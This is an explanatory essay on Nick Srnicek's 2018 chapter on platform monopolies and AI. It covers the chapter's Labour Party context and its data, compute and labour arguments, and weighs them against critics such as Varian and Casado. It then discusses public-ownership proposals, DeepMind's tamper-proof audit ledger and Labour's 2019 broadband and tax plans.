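# Nick Srnicek's "Platform Monopolies and the Political Economy of AI" (2018)

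## The chapter, its author and the Labour Party of 2018

In September 2018 the political economist Nick Srnicek published a twelve-page chapter called "Platform Monopolies and the Political Economy of AI". He argued that the large digital companies known as platforms tend towards monopoly, and that artificial intelligence strengthens this tendency. He proposed bringing such companies into public or co-operative ownership. The chapter appeared in *Economics for the Many*, a book of essays that John McDonnell edited while he was shadow chancellor, the Labour Party's chief spokesman on the economy in opposition.

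The sources for the chapter's claims are a summary by Baxendale and citations by Pieter Verdegem, whose *Dismantling AI capitalism* (2022) covers much of the same ground. Srnicek's interviews and essays from 2018 to 2020 explain his reasoning at greater length, but they are evidence of what he thought in those years rather than of the chapter's wording.

Much of McDonnell's programme concerned ownership, which helps explain why a book that also covers tax avoidance, public banks and regional devolution includes an essay on AI. In *For the Many, Not the Few*, an edited version of his introduction to the book, McDonnell (2018) defended calls to take water, energy, the Royal Mail and the railways into public ownership. He also wanted new firms that use new technologies to draw on the co-operative movement, and he counted the "emerging digital economy" among the pressures that left Labour little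 time to prepare. Srnicek gave a reason to extend this programme to the technology industry.

### A party close to office

Labour had lost the general election of June 2017, but its share of the vote rose by 9.5 points to 40 per cent and it gained 30 seats for a total of 262, as Cowan (2017) recorded in *2017 General Election Results*. That left it 64 seats short of a majority. The Conservatives, whom many had expected to win by a landslide, finished eight seats short, according to London Datastore's *The 2017 General Election*. With no party holding a majority, another election could have come at almost any time. McDonnell said he did not know how long the existing government would last and called the prospect of a Labour one "very real", so his contributors were writing for people who might soon run the Treasury.

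Verso, a left-wing publisher, brought out McDonnell's collection *Economics for the Many* on 18 September 2018. Srnicek's chapter is the twelfth of sixteen. The next is "A New Deal for Data" by Francesca Bria, who was then in charge of digital policy for the city of Barcelona. Joe Guinan and Thomas Hanna wrote on democratic ownership, and Guy Standing wrote the closing essay on "rentier capitalism", an economy in which owners live off assets that others must pay to use. In a review of the book, Haynes (2018) noted that Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister, had given it some publicity by misquoting it in the House of Commons.

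McDonnell drew his authors from the New Economics conferences, public events he started in 2016 to widen economic debate beyond Westminster. Srnicek was on the programme almost from the beginning. *The future is here* (Towler, 2016) previewed an evening event in February 2016 at which Srnicek, Bria and Susskind would discuss technology and the future of work. Towler described the hope that automation would free people from long hours of unrewarding labour.

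Two years later Srnicek came back with a different subject. On 10 February 2018 Labour held a conference on its report *Alternative Models of Ownership*, which weighed co-operative, municipal and national ownership against private property, as Independent Labour Publications reported in *Corbyn Promises Public Ownership with Democratic Control* (2018). Srnicek spoke in the session on digital technology about why platforms become monopolies and what a government could do about them, according to New Socialist's write-up of the session, *Labour's New Economics Conference*. The chapter came out in September.

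### From work to ownership

Srnicek earned his doctorate in international relations at the London School of Economics. He joined King's College London in 2017 and was a lecturer in digital economy there when the chapter came out. He was already well known on the British left for two books.

He wrote the first, *Inventing the Future* (2015), with Alex Williams. They proposed a universal basic income and a shorter working week as a response to automation, and they wanted the left to stop treating the provision of paid work as its purpose. The book reached Labour quickly. In November 2015 McDonnell gave a speech under the slogan "socialism with an iPad", and Cant (2015), in *'Socialism with an iPad'*, saw a "fairly direct correlation" between the speech's ideas and those of Srnicek and Williams. Cant was inferring influence from resemblance, and he also noted that McDonnell had drawn on John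 Maynard Keynes's forecast of a fifteen-hour week when discussing automation. Still, when the historian Lise Butler interviewed Srnicek for the journal *Renewal* in early 2018, she introduced both of his books as influences on the Labour leadership.

That interview, which Srnicek and Butler published as *Technology, capitalism, and the future of the left* (2018), is the best guide to his thinking in the months before the chapter. In it he admitted that he and Williams had never discussed ownership in the first book, though he now thought it "absolutely crucial". He recalled that Swedish trade unionists and others in the 1970s had pressed for workers to own and control large parts of industry, and he took the strength of business opposition as a sign of how much had been at stake.

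The second book, *Platform Capitalism* (2017), started as a sequel to the first. Srnicek told Butler that he had meant to ask what the internet of things, 3D printing and similar technologies could do in a post-capitalist society. He found plenty of cultural and political criticism of technology companies but no systematic account of their economics, and every writer used the word "platform" differently, so he wrote about that instead. The publisher's description of *Platform Capitalism* traces these companies back through the financial crisis of 2008 and the dot-com boom to the long economic slowdown that began in the 1970s. Srnicek distrusted the academic habit of announcing a new kind of capitalism, and wanted a sober look at how much had changed. He has continued with the subject in *Silicon Empires*, which deals with the struggle between large companies and states to control AI and which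 Progressive Geographies noted in *Nick Srnicek, Silicon Empires* (2026).

Butler also asked him how well the circle around Jeremy Corbyn, Labour's leader, was coping with automation and the changing nature of work. "I think that they fully get it, actually," he answered. He cited McDonnell's conferences, where the party kept inviting people with radical ideas, and McDonnell's exercises to prepare for investors pulling their money out of Britain. But he was worried about the trade unions, whose leaders he thought would fight automation to save jobs when they could be fighting for free time.

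Srnicek's account is sympathetic, since he had spoken at the events he was praising. The party was also less uniform than he made it sound. New Socialist welcomed the February session as a major improvement on the digital strategy that a Labour shadow minister had set out two months earlier. Butler's question was about work, and Srnicek did not claim that Corbyn's advisers had taken up his newer argument about monopoly, which he was still making to them.

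### The concepts behind the argument

A platform, in Srnicek's usage, is a business that connects two or more groups and records what they do. His everyday comparison is a shopping mall, which brings shops and customers together. In *Bigger Than the USSR*, an interview with Tobias Haberkorn, he contrasted platforms with a traditional carmaker, which buys parts, assembles cars and sells them. Uber, by contrast, needs enough drivers to attract riders and enough riders to attract drivers. Unlike a mall, a digital platform handles every search, purchase and journey through its own systems, so the company can collect data on all sides at once. Srnicek thought this explained why the model had spread well beyond Silicon Valley. In an essay for the think tank IPPR, *The challenges of platform capitalism*, he gave the example of John Deere, a farm machinery maker that was building a platform to link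 farmers, seed and chemical producers, and tractors, and was using the resulting data to improve its own products.

Srnicek also used "platform" for companies that provide the equipment on which others run their businesses, such as Amazon when it rents out computing power. The two senses overlap, but the difference between them matters for AI. A company that rents an AI system to a bank or a hospital looks more like an ordinary supplier than a company that brings two groups together, so an argument about malls and ride-hailing does not automatically apply to it.

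The main force behind platform monopoly is the network effect, in which a service becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Srnicek's example is Facebook. Someone who dislikes the company, its surveillance and its founder will probably join anyway, because their friends and family are already there. Each new member gives the next person another reason to join, while a rival with no members has very little to offer, even if its software is better.

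Srnicek concluded that many platforms are natural monopolies. Economists use the term for a market that one supplier can serve more cheaply or better than several could, and water is the textbook case. Suppose it costs £10 million to lay pipes for a town of 10,000 households. One company can recover the money at £1,000 per household. If two companies each lay a full set of pipes and win half the town, both must recover £2,000 per household, so competition doubles the cost of the pipes without any added benefit. Railways have a similar structure, and governments have long regulated or owned both industries for this reason. A large social network's advantage is mostly that it is more useful, since ten networks with a tenth of the population each would be worse for nearly everyone than a single one. Srnicek therefore told Haberkorn that breaking the platforms up would be counterproductive. The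 same reasoning made his argument suit Labour, which already planned to bring water and rail into public ownership.

Srnicek treats AI as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most industries use. Electricity is the standard example. Verdegem also puts AI in this category and stresses that such technologies alter a society's economic and social structures. Srnicek's point was commercial. He told Butler that companies in any industry could apply AI, not just those running search engines and social media. A monopoly in online search gives its owner power over advertisers and publishers, but if a few companies controlled a technology that every other company needed, they could charge the whole economy for access.

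The AI Srnicek had in mind was machine learning. In a process called training, engineers give a program many examples of a task instead of writing out rules for it, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers come close to the correct ones. In Srnicek's example, engineers with enough patient records can train a program to estimate whether a tumour is likely to be cancerous. Training takes data and compute, the processing power of chips and data centres, and each use of the finished system takes further compute. In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) similarly describe deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind ChatGPT, as consuming vast amounts of data and compute.

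In early 2018 Srnicek explained the platforms' advantage in AI almost entirely by their data. He told Butler that only companies with a lot of data could do AI, and that these were the platforms that had spent years collecting it. More users would bring more data and so a better product, which would attract more users. By June 2020, in *Data, Compute, Labour*, Srnicek (2020) argued that the monopolisation of AI was not primarily a matter of data, and gave compute and skilled labour a much larger role.

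### AI as a question about competition

Most people who discussed the economics of AI in 2018 focused on jobs. The Institute of Development Studies' *Labour Party Conference Fringe* (2017) advertised a meeting on decent work in a digital world at Labour's annual conference in September 2017. It cited the roughly three million truck drivers in the United States, whose work self-driving vehicles might take over, and described 89 per cent of call-centre jobs in the Philippines as at risk. Verso's description of *Economics for the Many* named automation and climate change as the big challenges ahead and did not mention monopoly in AI.

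Srnicek thought this left out the more interesting half of the subject. In his interview with Butler he complained that people often discussed AI "solely via its effect on automation", when it was also changing how companies are organised and how they compete. He noticed that Google had begun to call itself an "AI-first" company, and he saw Amazon, Facebook and China's Alibaba moving the same way. Businesses that had started in search, shopping and social media were converging on one technology, and he thought they were competing to control it.

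At the February conference, Michael Jacobs, who directed IPPR's Commission on Economic Justice, spoke just before Srnicek. New Socialist reported that Jacobs warned automation would shift income from workers to the owners of capital, and that he proposed stronger unions and perhaps a public investment fund in response. Jacobs was concerned with how workers and owners would divide the gains, while Srnicek was asking how the gains would be divided among the owners, and whether a few technology companies could make all other businesses depend on them. Either problem could arise without the other. AI might destroy hardly any jobs and still leave a handful of companies collecting a fee from every industry, which retraining and a basic income would not address. It might instead destroy a great many jobs while dozens of suppliers competed to sell it cheaply.

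Srnicek was not alone in worrying about platform monopolies. Jacobs also talked about the market dominance of Apple and Facebook, and the concern was by then common well outside the left. MIT Technology Review's *Let's make private data into a public good*, for instance, compared online platforms with railways and water, and observed that governments had regulated the older industries heavily but left the platforms largely alone. Srnicek also continued to discuss work. He told Butler that automation would hit developing countries hardest, because it threatened the low-wage manufacturing through which poor countries had traditionally grown richer. His distinctive step was to join the debates about platforms and automation by treating AI as the next thing the platforms would monopolise.

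## Why AI would tend towards monopoly

Srnicek's argument that AI would tend towards monopoly has five steps. Verdegem cites the chapter for a version of each of the first three, and the last two come from Srnicek's *Renewal* interview.

1. Machine learning needs a lot of data. In Srnicek and Butler's interview this is a strict condition, and companies without the data cannot do AI at all. Verdegem cites the chapter for something milder: better access to data gives a company more opportunities to train its models.
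2. Platforms hold the data. Verdegem cites the chapter for the view that platforms lead the digital economy because of the data they extract and the skills their workers gained by analysing it.
3. Better AI makes a better service, which attracts more users, who produce more data. This is the data feedback loop, and Verdegem cites the chapter for it directly. He also cites it for the claim that data and network effects together strengthen companies that are already ahead.
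4. AI is useful in every industry, so every company will eventually need it.
5. A few firms will therefore own AI and rent it to everyone else for a fee.

The fee in the fifth step would be economic rent, meaning income from controlling something others need. Srnicek draws the broader conclusion about AI and monopoly in the chapter itself, and repeated it in the collection *Work in the Future* (Srnicek, 2020).

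The first three steps explain why a leading search engine would stay ahead in search. The argument is harder to extend to every industry, because data from one task mostly improves performance on that task. Millions of searches do not help a program recognise a tumour, for example. Srnicek's medical example depends on patient records, which hospitals hold and platforms do not.

Google faced a problem of this kind when it began work on speech recognition with no data and no experts. In *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization*, Hal Varian (2019), Google's chief economist, described how the company hired experts who set up a voice-operated telephone directory. A caller would name a pizzeria and its street, the system would offer a number, and the caller's response showed whether the system had understood. Millions of these requests became the training data. The episode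 weakens the second step, since Google did not start with the data it needed. It supports the fifth, because few companies could afford to run a telephone service mainly to collect recordings.

### What a rival loses with half the data

How much protection the loop gives depends on how much worse a product becomes with less data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an image-recognition program's error rate falls by a fifth each time its maker doubles the number of training examples. The program gets 6.0 per cent of images wrong with one million examples, 4.8 per cent with two million and 3.84 per cent with four million. In general, the error rate is 6.0 per cent × 0.8^*d*, where *d* is the number of doublings from one million.

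Suppose the market leader has four million examples and its only rival has two million. The rival makes 25 per cent more mistakes, but the gap is only 0.96 percentage points, or about one extra mistake in every 104 images. Someone who used the program ten times a day would see an extra mistake about every ten days, and might well choose between the two products on price or habit. A hospital that bought similar software to read 100,000 scans a year would have good reason to care about the difference, because the rival's product would give 960 more wrong readings.

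Suppose customers generate another four million examples. If they all notice the difference and choose the leader, the leader gets all the new data. If nobody notices, the two companies might split it equally.

| | Leader's examples | Leader's error | Rival's examples | Rival's error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 million | 3.84% | 2 million | 4.80% | 0.96 |
| Leader gets all the new data | 8 million | 3.07% | 2 million | 4.80% | 1.73 |
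| Companies split the new data | 6 million | 3.37% | 4 million | 3.84% | 0.47 |

The gap nearly doubles in the first outcome and halves in the second. When it grows, the next group of customers has a stronger reason to choose the leader. The learning curve is the same in both cases, so the loop tips the market only if users can tell the products apart and choose accordingly.

### Diminishing returns

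The example also shows diminishing returns to data, which critics of the data argument emphasise. The second million examples cut the error rate by 1.2 points, while the next two million cut it by 0.96 points, an average of 0.48 points per million.

Varian argued at a conference in September 2017, a year before Srnicek's chapter came out, that data has diminishing returns like any other input to production. One of his examples is a Stanford collection of 20,580 photographs covering 120 breeds of dog. Programs identify the breed more accurately as they train on more of the photographs, but the improvement slows. He also pointed to ImageNet, a competition in image recognition. The winning programs' error rate fell over several years even though the number of training images stayed the same, and Varian credited the improvement to better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

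Varian also objected to calling the loop a "data network effect". When a person joins a social network, its other members benefit more or less automatically, whereas a company that collects data gets nothing from it until it pays skilled people to put it to use. Varian classed this as learning by doing, the familiar process by which manufacturers get better at making something as they make more of it. His rule of thumb is that unit costs fall by 10 to 25 per cent with each doubling of output. The illustrative figure of a fifth falls within that range, although Varian was describing costs, not errors. On this view, AI companies have the same kind of lead as any experienced producer, and rivals in other industries have often closed such leads.

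The venture capital investors Martin Casado and Peter Lauten (2019) added in *The Empty Promise of Data Moats* that new data becomes more expensive. They described a chatbot for customer support. Many customers ask where their package is, so a company soon has enough examples to answer that question. Most other enquiries are messier, and customers ask many of them only once. In this case the share of enquiries that the data covered levelled off at about 40 per cent, after which collecting more brought no advantage. A social network, by contrast, can recruit members more cheaply as more people join.

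Together, these points make a strong case against the second and third steps. A newcomer needs only enough data to reach the flat part of the curve, where the leader gains very little from its next million examples, and it may be able to buy, share or generate that data. Casado and Lauten knew of a start-up with a handful of engineers that trained its system on artificial data and beat two large incumbents that had decades of records.

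A single winner can still emerge despite diminishing returns. The table above includes them, and the leader still pulls further ahead when customers notice the gap. Casado and Lauten conceded this point with a medical example. Doctors are far more likely to use a cancer screen that is 85 per cent accurate than one that is 80 per cent accurate, and their use of it supplies more data. The two investors thought that a few such markets could end up with one dominant supplier. The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, who edited the volume containing Varian's paper, took the danger more seriously. Srnicek cites them and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as worrying that early leads in AI and data would keep growing.

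Both camps can accept the same learning curve but differ over how many markets resemble cancer screening, where buyers care about a few points of accuracy, and how many resemble customer support. Varian thought that accuracy was already very high and that it was unclear how much users would value further improvement. That was reasonable for labelling photographs in 2017, but much less so for tasks at which the best programs still often failed. He also worked for the company with perhaps the most to lose if regulators decided that data protects monopolies. The ImageNet result holds regardless of who reported it, but it shows only that programs could improve a great deal without more data, not how much they would have gained from having more.

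Varian's paper also raises a problem for the fifth step, because having few suppliers does not guarantee high prices. The major cloud companies, which rent out computing power, were all charging about a tenth of a cent to recognise an image. If their services became interchangeable, he expected them to keep undercutting one another. Srnicek, by contrast, told Haberkorn that a company with a monopoly in AI could charge "an exorbitant amount of money". Varian also described how a small number of sellers can avoid a price war. If two petrol stations across the street from each other immediately match any price cut, neither gains by cutting, and both prices stay high. So for the fifth step to hold, one supplier has to be clearly better, customers have to find it hard to switch, or the suppliers have to stop competing on price.

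### Compute and labour

If hardware and expertise explain the progress on ImageNet, companies with the most of both should have an advantage. Srnicek built his 2020 essay "Data, Compute, Labour" around these two inputs.

Srnicek began with the cost of entry. The compute used to train the largest models had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, according to a figure OpenAI published in May 2018. That is about 18 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $73.5 billion on capital investment in 2019. That total overstates their spending on AI because it also covers things like Amazon's warehouses, and Srnicek acknowledged that the companies did not publish detailed figures for data centres. The large companies had also begun to design their own chips, which made competing with them even more expensive.

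Srnicek's example of a costly model was AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. He gave an estimate of $35 million for its training. Varian had mentioned the same program because it generated its own data by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero therefore shows that a company can overcome a shortage of data and still have to spend heavily on compute.

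Varian thought that hardware did not favour large companies, since a company can expand by adding chips, racks or data centres, so doubling its capacity roughly doubles the cost, and a small company can rent what it needs by the hour. This is a good answer for a small company that wants to label some photographs. It is less convincing for one that wants to train a leading model, because it must pay for the whole training run before it sells anything, whether it owns the machines or rents them. A training bill of $35 million comes to $350 per customer with 100,000 customers, and $3.50 with ten million. The supplier with the most customers can therefore charge the least, as with water pipes in a natural monopoly, even if computers are no cheaper in bulk.

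Speed was the next advantage. Engineers cannot predict which version of a model will perform best, so they train many versions, adjust the settings, test each one on unfamiliar data and fix what goes wrong. If, hypothetically, a training run took one company a day and another ten days, the first could try thirty versions in a month and the second only three. Srnicek argued that the faster company would bring better models to its users sooner. It could also retrain them more often, which matters because a model gets worse as its training data becomes outdated.

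Casado and Lauten had noticed the same decay but thought it wore away a leader's advantage, because old data loses value and a collection takes more work to maintain as it grows. Decay helps challengers if fresh data is hard to get, but it helps the company with more compute if fresh data is plentiful and retraining is expensive.

Large data centres also let researchers try ideas that nobody else can yet afford to try. Srnicek quoted an investor who compared a very large computer to "a time warp", because its owner can do things today that may not be economical for another decade. He accepted that smaller firms might eventually benefit from these discoveries, but by then the large companies would have moved on.

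The other input was labour. Few people knew how to use such hardware well, and only the largest companies could afford their salaries. DeepMind spent nearly £400 million on staff and related costs in 2018. Srnicek added that researchers were leaving universities for the compute as well as the money. A company with more machines therefore finds it easier to hire the people who can make the most of them.

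Srnicek saw free software as part of the same recruitment effort. Google gives away TensorFlow, a set of tools for building machine-learning programs. Students who learn on it arrive at Google already familiar with its way of working, and outside developers build a community around the product. Varian had listed TensorFlow among the free resources that made AI accessible to small companies. Both descriptions can be true, since a start-up may save a lot of money by using Google's tools while also training Google's future employees. Varian agreed that a shortage of skilled people was the main bottleneck, but he expected universities to remove it by educating more of them.

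Srnicek's figures show that competing in AI had become expensive, but they are weaker evidence that AI was becoming a monopoly. Three companies spending tens of billions of dollars a year on similar equipment may be competing hard with one another, and high salaries can mean that several employers are bidding for the same people. His mechanisms explain why small firms would struggle to join the leaders, but not why only one or two leaders would remain.

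### A different explanation for the same conclusion

There is little sign that compute played a large part in the chapter. The best evidence comes from Verdegem, who discusses data and compute separately and cites Srnicek on both. He cites the chapter for data, but for compute he cites a 2019 lecture in which Srnicek said that the owners of AI infrastructure become "global rentiers" and smaller companies depend on their hardware. An essay published by the AI Now Institute cites "Srnicek 2018" just before listing data, compute, staff and users as the things machine learning thrives on, but the citation is only for the phrase "political economy of AI", and the list is the essay's own. Srnicek may well mention computers somewhere in twelve pages on AI, but nothing suggests that he used them to explain monopoly.

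His other statements from the period are consistent with this. In the *Renewal* interview he mentioned training hardware once, in a list of things Google owns. By the later conversation with Haberkorn he had added labour to his account, naming data and the rising salaries of skilled workers as two key factors in AI. Compute became prominent in the 2019 lecture and the 2020 essay.

Srnicek still believed that a few firms would control AI and that better models would attract more users, but the essay corrects his earlier account of why control would be concentrated. He now criticised scholars and policymakers for focusing on data, without mentioning that he had put it first himself two years earlier. He had also come to doubt that opening data up would achieve much.

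The correction also changes which companies the argument applies to. Companies with a great many users are best placed to own AI if data is decisive, but the advantage goes to those with data centres if compute is. Srnicek's 2018 list of contenders included Facebook. In 2020 he added up the spending of the three big cloud companies, which meant leaving out Facebook and adding Microsoft.

It also becomes easier to imagine a successful AI company that is not a platform. A start-up with no users could train a leading model if somebody else paid for the compute, although it might depend on whoever owned the machines. Srnicek discusses this dependence in The Blockchain Socialist's *AI, Empire, and the Left's Missing Voice w/ Nick Srnicek*, a podcast interview about *Silicon Empires*.

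## What Srnicek proposed, and what Labour did

Baxendale, a free-market critic, lists three proposals from the chapter: socialising the platforms, possibly as co-operatives; keeping tamper-proof records of how organisations use data; and having councils run data platforms that could support local rivals to Uber. In the *Renewal* interview, Srnicek also suggested that the public should own health data and pay Google to work on it.

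### From natural monopoly to public ownership

Srnicek acknowledged that people gain from large platforms. He told Haberkorn that Uber is more convenient than ordinary taxis, and that Gmail users benefit when the service copies details from their messages into their calendars. Breaking up a platform would put these benefits at risk. A divided social network would be less useful to its members, and many would drift to whichever part grew fastest.

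But a private owner can exploit a monopoly. Srnicek's example was Amazon's search for a second headquarters, in which cities competed to offer the company tax breaks. He also doubted that Facebook could regulate itself, because it makes its money from advertising and earns more when it knows more about its users. He concluded that governments should at least regulate the platforms as public utilities, and ideally bring them into common ownership.

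A natural monopoly can be either regulated or publicly owned. Private companies supply water in England under a regulator, while a public body supplies it in Scotland. To justify preferring public ownership, Srnicek must also argue that regulation cannot overcome a private owner's incentives. This is plausible for a company that sells advertising, because if a regulator forbids one use of personal data, the company will still profit from finding another. It is less plausible for a company that rents out AI for a fee, because the main complaint would be the price, and utility regulators have long experience of capping prices.

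His objection to break-ups also depends on where the regulator splits the company. Amazon's shop and its cloud business are separate services, and shoppers would lose little if different companies owned them. Regulators can also make rival networks connect, as telephone companies do. Anyone can ring a customer of another phone company, so callers get the benefit of one large network without one company owning it all.

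### Who would own the platforms

Srnicek told Butler that public ownership could be local, regional, international or co-operative, and did not have to mean ownership by the state. Each platform would need its own arrangement. He could fairly easily imagine a public version of Uber or a public social network, but he found a public search engine harder to imagine, and a public global AI company harder still.

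Srnicek gave Haberkorn two reasons why platforms would be hard to nationalise. First, earlier nationalisations dealt with a single market such as oil or railways, whereas Amazon sells groceries, makes computer hardware, runs warehouses and rents out computing power. Second, governments could take over a railway because the track lay inside their borders, but Google can serve a country without having any premises there. A British government that took over its London offices might gain very little of the search engine. Srnicek thought a transnational body would be the ideal owner, but he saw no institution that wanted the job and no popular movement demanding it. He described these as "mostly free-floating ideas".

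That is a large concession for an argument about AI, because public ownership looks most practical for taxis and least practical for the companies Srnicek expected to monopolise AI.

Baxendale's criticism concerns property and people's rights over their personal data. A government that takes shares without compensation confiscates people's savings, including those in pension funds. If it pays the market price, it pays in advance for the monopoly profits it hoped to end, because the price already includes the profits investors expect. The point about personal data applies to public owners as well as private ones. If a medical record belongs to the patient, a council has no better claim to it than Facebook does. A defender of Srnicek could reply that individual rights give people little bargaining power, since a company with a billion users can do without any one of them.

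Public ownership might also give the state access to everything its citizens search for, buy and write. Srnicek called the combination of platforms with a surveillance state a nightmare. He answered Butler by pointing to the postal service, which states have often owned, while the law prevents officials from opening letters at will. He thought this had worked well, and wanted similar laws for online communication, along with encryption and other technical barriers between the platforms and the government.

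The postal comparison works better for private messages than for AI. A postal worker needs to read only the address on the envelope, but a platform that trains AI on its users' data has to process the contents. Encryption that stopped the platform from reading the data would also cut off the data feedback loop. Privacy would therefore depend mostly on legal limits, which a later government could repeal.

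### A record that nobody can secretly alter

Eighteen months before Srnicek's chapter came out, DeepMind published *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit* (Suleyman and Laurie, 2017), which proposed a tamper-proof ledger of data use for the hospitals whose patient data the company handled. DeepMind already logged each use of the data, but whoever controls an ordinary log can edit it. The new ledger was meant to work in six steps.

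1. A hospital gives DeepMind patient data, along with instructions on how to use it.
2. Each time a DeepMind system uses a piece of data, it adds an entry that states what it used and why. For instance, the entry might say that the system checked a blood test for signs of acute kidney injury.
3. The software puts the entry through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. A change to a single character of the text produces a different code.
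4. The software joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the process until only one code is left. This last code, the root, depends on every entry in the ledger.
5. A hospital or national health body checks the roots. New entries produce a new root, but the old entries must still produce the old one. If they do not, somebody has changed or deleted something.
6. Hospital staff search the ledger through a website and set alarms for unusual uses.

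Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree. With it, someone can confirm that an entry belongs to a ledger of a million entries using only about twenty codes, because doubling the number one twenty times gives just over a million. Bitcoin's blockchain protects its records in a similar way, but it relies on strangers who use huge amounts of electricity on calculations to prevent abuse. Suleyman and Laurie thought the health service could avoid these calculations because it already had institutions that everyone trusted.

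The hashes protect the entries from alteration, but they do not guarantee that the entries are true or complete. Every hash would still match if an engineer copied patient records with a program that did not write to the ledger, or if a system logged a false reason for using some data. Suleyman and Laurie acknowledged the danger of unlogged use. They wanted mathematical proofs about the software and expert inspections of the data centre to show that nothing else was accessing the data, and they were interested in ways to guarantee the hardware too. They also warned of gaps when data moved between organisations' systems.

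An accurate record also does not make a use of data lawful. DeepMind's first agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave the company patient records for an app that alerts doctors to kidney injury. TechCrunch reported that the data protection regulator ruled the arrangement unlawful because patients would not have reasonably expected their records to be used to develop an app. A perfect ledger would have recorded that use, and might have helped someone object sooner, but only if they knew what the law allowed.

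A change of ownership is even harder to guard against. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018), a group of outsiders DeepMind had invited to scrutinise its health work, asked what would stop Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, from ordering it to break its promises. Google absorbed the health team later that year. IT Pro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* quoted the privacy campaigner Phil Booth, who accused DeepMind's owners of handing Google the team and its data despite a promise to keep the data away from it.

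In June, shortly before Srnicek's chapter appeared, King (2018) said in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that DeepMind was still building the ledger. Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues showed that the basic idea was workable by building a comparable system called VAMS, in which people can look up requests for their own records and auditors can search for breaches of policy. One version used Trillian, the open-source software that DeepMind had chosen, and handled 102 updates a second. The intended uses include logging British investigators' requests for communications data, which average about one every nine seconds during working hours. But VAMS logs requests for data, so it cannot show what the recipient does with the data afterwards.

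### Hiring Google as a contractor

An audit log also doesn't change who receives the profits, as Srnicek's proposal for health data would. He told Butler that the public should own the data and treat Google as an "algorithmic factory", which takes in raw material and returns something more useful. For example, Google would earn a fee for training a model to detect tumours, and the public would own the finished model. The health service could then hire another company to run or improve it, and Google could not charge hospitals rent for a product made from their own patients' records.

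DeepMind argued to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel that the value of a medical AI product comes not only from data but also from expertise in machine learning, medicine and safe software, and from the work of making data usable. In a project with Moorfields Eye Hospital, for instance, the partners had to correct coding errors in old patient data before researchers could use it. DeepMind suggested that companies could repay the health service with free or discounted use of the product, a share of the revenue, or an improved dataset for future research.

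Srnicek's scheme can accommodate most of this. A builder also contributes skill and labour, but the client pays for them and owns the house. Bargaining power is a more serious problem. If only one or two companies can train the model, they can refuse to work on those terms, and a health service without its own engineers or computers would struggle to train one itself. The scheme also assumes that hospital records account for most of what the model learns. If a company trained the model mainly on other data and only adjusted it with the records, the public would have a weaker claim to it.

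By 2020 Srnicek had come to doubt policies that dealt only with data. He warned that opening up data could be counter-productive because AI also needs compute. The largest companies would get more free data, while everyone else would train their models on Amazon's servers. The warning applies most directly to data that anyone may take, and less to the health scheme, in which the public decides who works on the data and on what terms. It is also relevant to the commons of city data that Bria proposes in the book's next chapter, because the companies with the most compute can make the most of such a commons unless the city controls who uses it.

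### Local rivals to Uber

Council data platforms face a different obstacle. Data on when and where people travel would help a new taxi service put its cars in the right places, but the service would still have to find drivers, and passengers will not wait long for a service with few drivers.

The closest thing to a trial was in Austin, Texas, where Uber and Lyft stopped operating in a dispute over local regulations. Several new services took their place, including Ride Austin, a non-profit that aimed to pay and treat its drivers well. Srnicek told Haberkorn that Ride Austin's ridership fell by about 70 per cent when Uber and Lyft returned.

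A loss on that scale also makes the remaining journeys more expensive, because fewer rides have to cover the cost of maintaining the app. Drivers with fewer passengers may leave, making the remaining passengers wait longer.

Srnicek thought the contest in Austin was unfair, though passengers may simply have preferred Uber and Lyft. His reasons were that Uber could use its investors' money to undercut a rival's fares, and that one competitor had accused it of booking and cancelling rides to tie up drivers. He concluded that cities might have to ban the large platforms before an alternative could compete. He pointed to Ethiopia, where a ban on foreign ride-hailing companies had led to domestic services designed for slow internet and few smartphones. A ban is much more drastic than setting up a council data platform, and a council would have to defend it to residents who liked using Uber.

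### Labour's 2019 manifesto

In the December 2019 general election, Labour promised public ownership of the cables that carry the internet, but not of the platforms that run on them. McDonnell (2019), in *This is public ownership for the future*, announced free full-fibre broadband for everyone by 2030. A new public body, British Broadband, would take over Openreach, which had laid most of the existing full-fibre network, and parts of three other BT divisions. BT would keep its mobile network, EE, and its television business. Workers and consumers would help manage the service, which fits Srnicek's broad idea of public ownership.

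The costing assumed a single national network. McDonnell started with a consultancy's estimate of £20.3 billion, subtracted £5 billion that the government had already promised but not spent, and got £15.3 billion. BT's shareholders would receive government bonds in exchange for their shares. Parliament would set the price, which shareholders might object to because the state was also the buyer. Labour's costings document, *Funding Real Change* (2019), described such exchanges as fiscally neutral because the state gains a company as well as a debt.

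Under Labour's plan, technology companies would contribute through tax. Labour wanted to tax each multinational on a share of its worldwide profits that matched the share of its sales, workforce and operations in Britain. A company with global profits of £10 billion and a tenth of its business in Britain would be taxed on £1 billion, even if its accounts showed most of the profit in a tax haven. At Labour's proposed main rate of 26 per cent, it would owe £260 million. Labour expected the tax to raise £6.3 billion in 2023–24. McDonnell put the network's maintenance at about £230 million a year, while Verdict reported a Labour estimate of £579 million for operating costs. The expected revenue was more than ten times either figure.

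In its announcement, the Labour Party (2019) named Amazon, Facebook and Google among the companies that would help to pay. Such a tax avoids the problem of nationalising a global company, because Britain needs to measure only the British share of the company's business. But it leaves the monopolies in place and gives the Treasury a reason to want them to stay profitable.

According to Computer Weekly's *General Election 2019* (2019), Labour also promised in its manifesto to challenge the technology giants' "monopolistic hold" on advertising revenue, fine companies that failed to deal with online abuse, and introduce a charter of digital rights. It cited AI as one reason the country needed better connections. LabourList's *The complete guide to Labour's 2019 manifesto* (2019) lists the main candidates for public ownership as the six largest energy companies, Royal Mail, the railways and broadband,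 with no platform or AI company among them.

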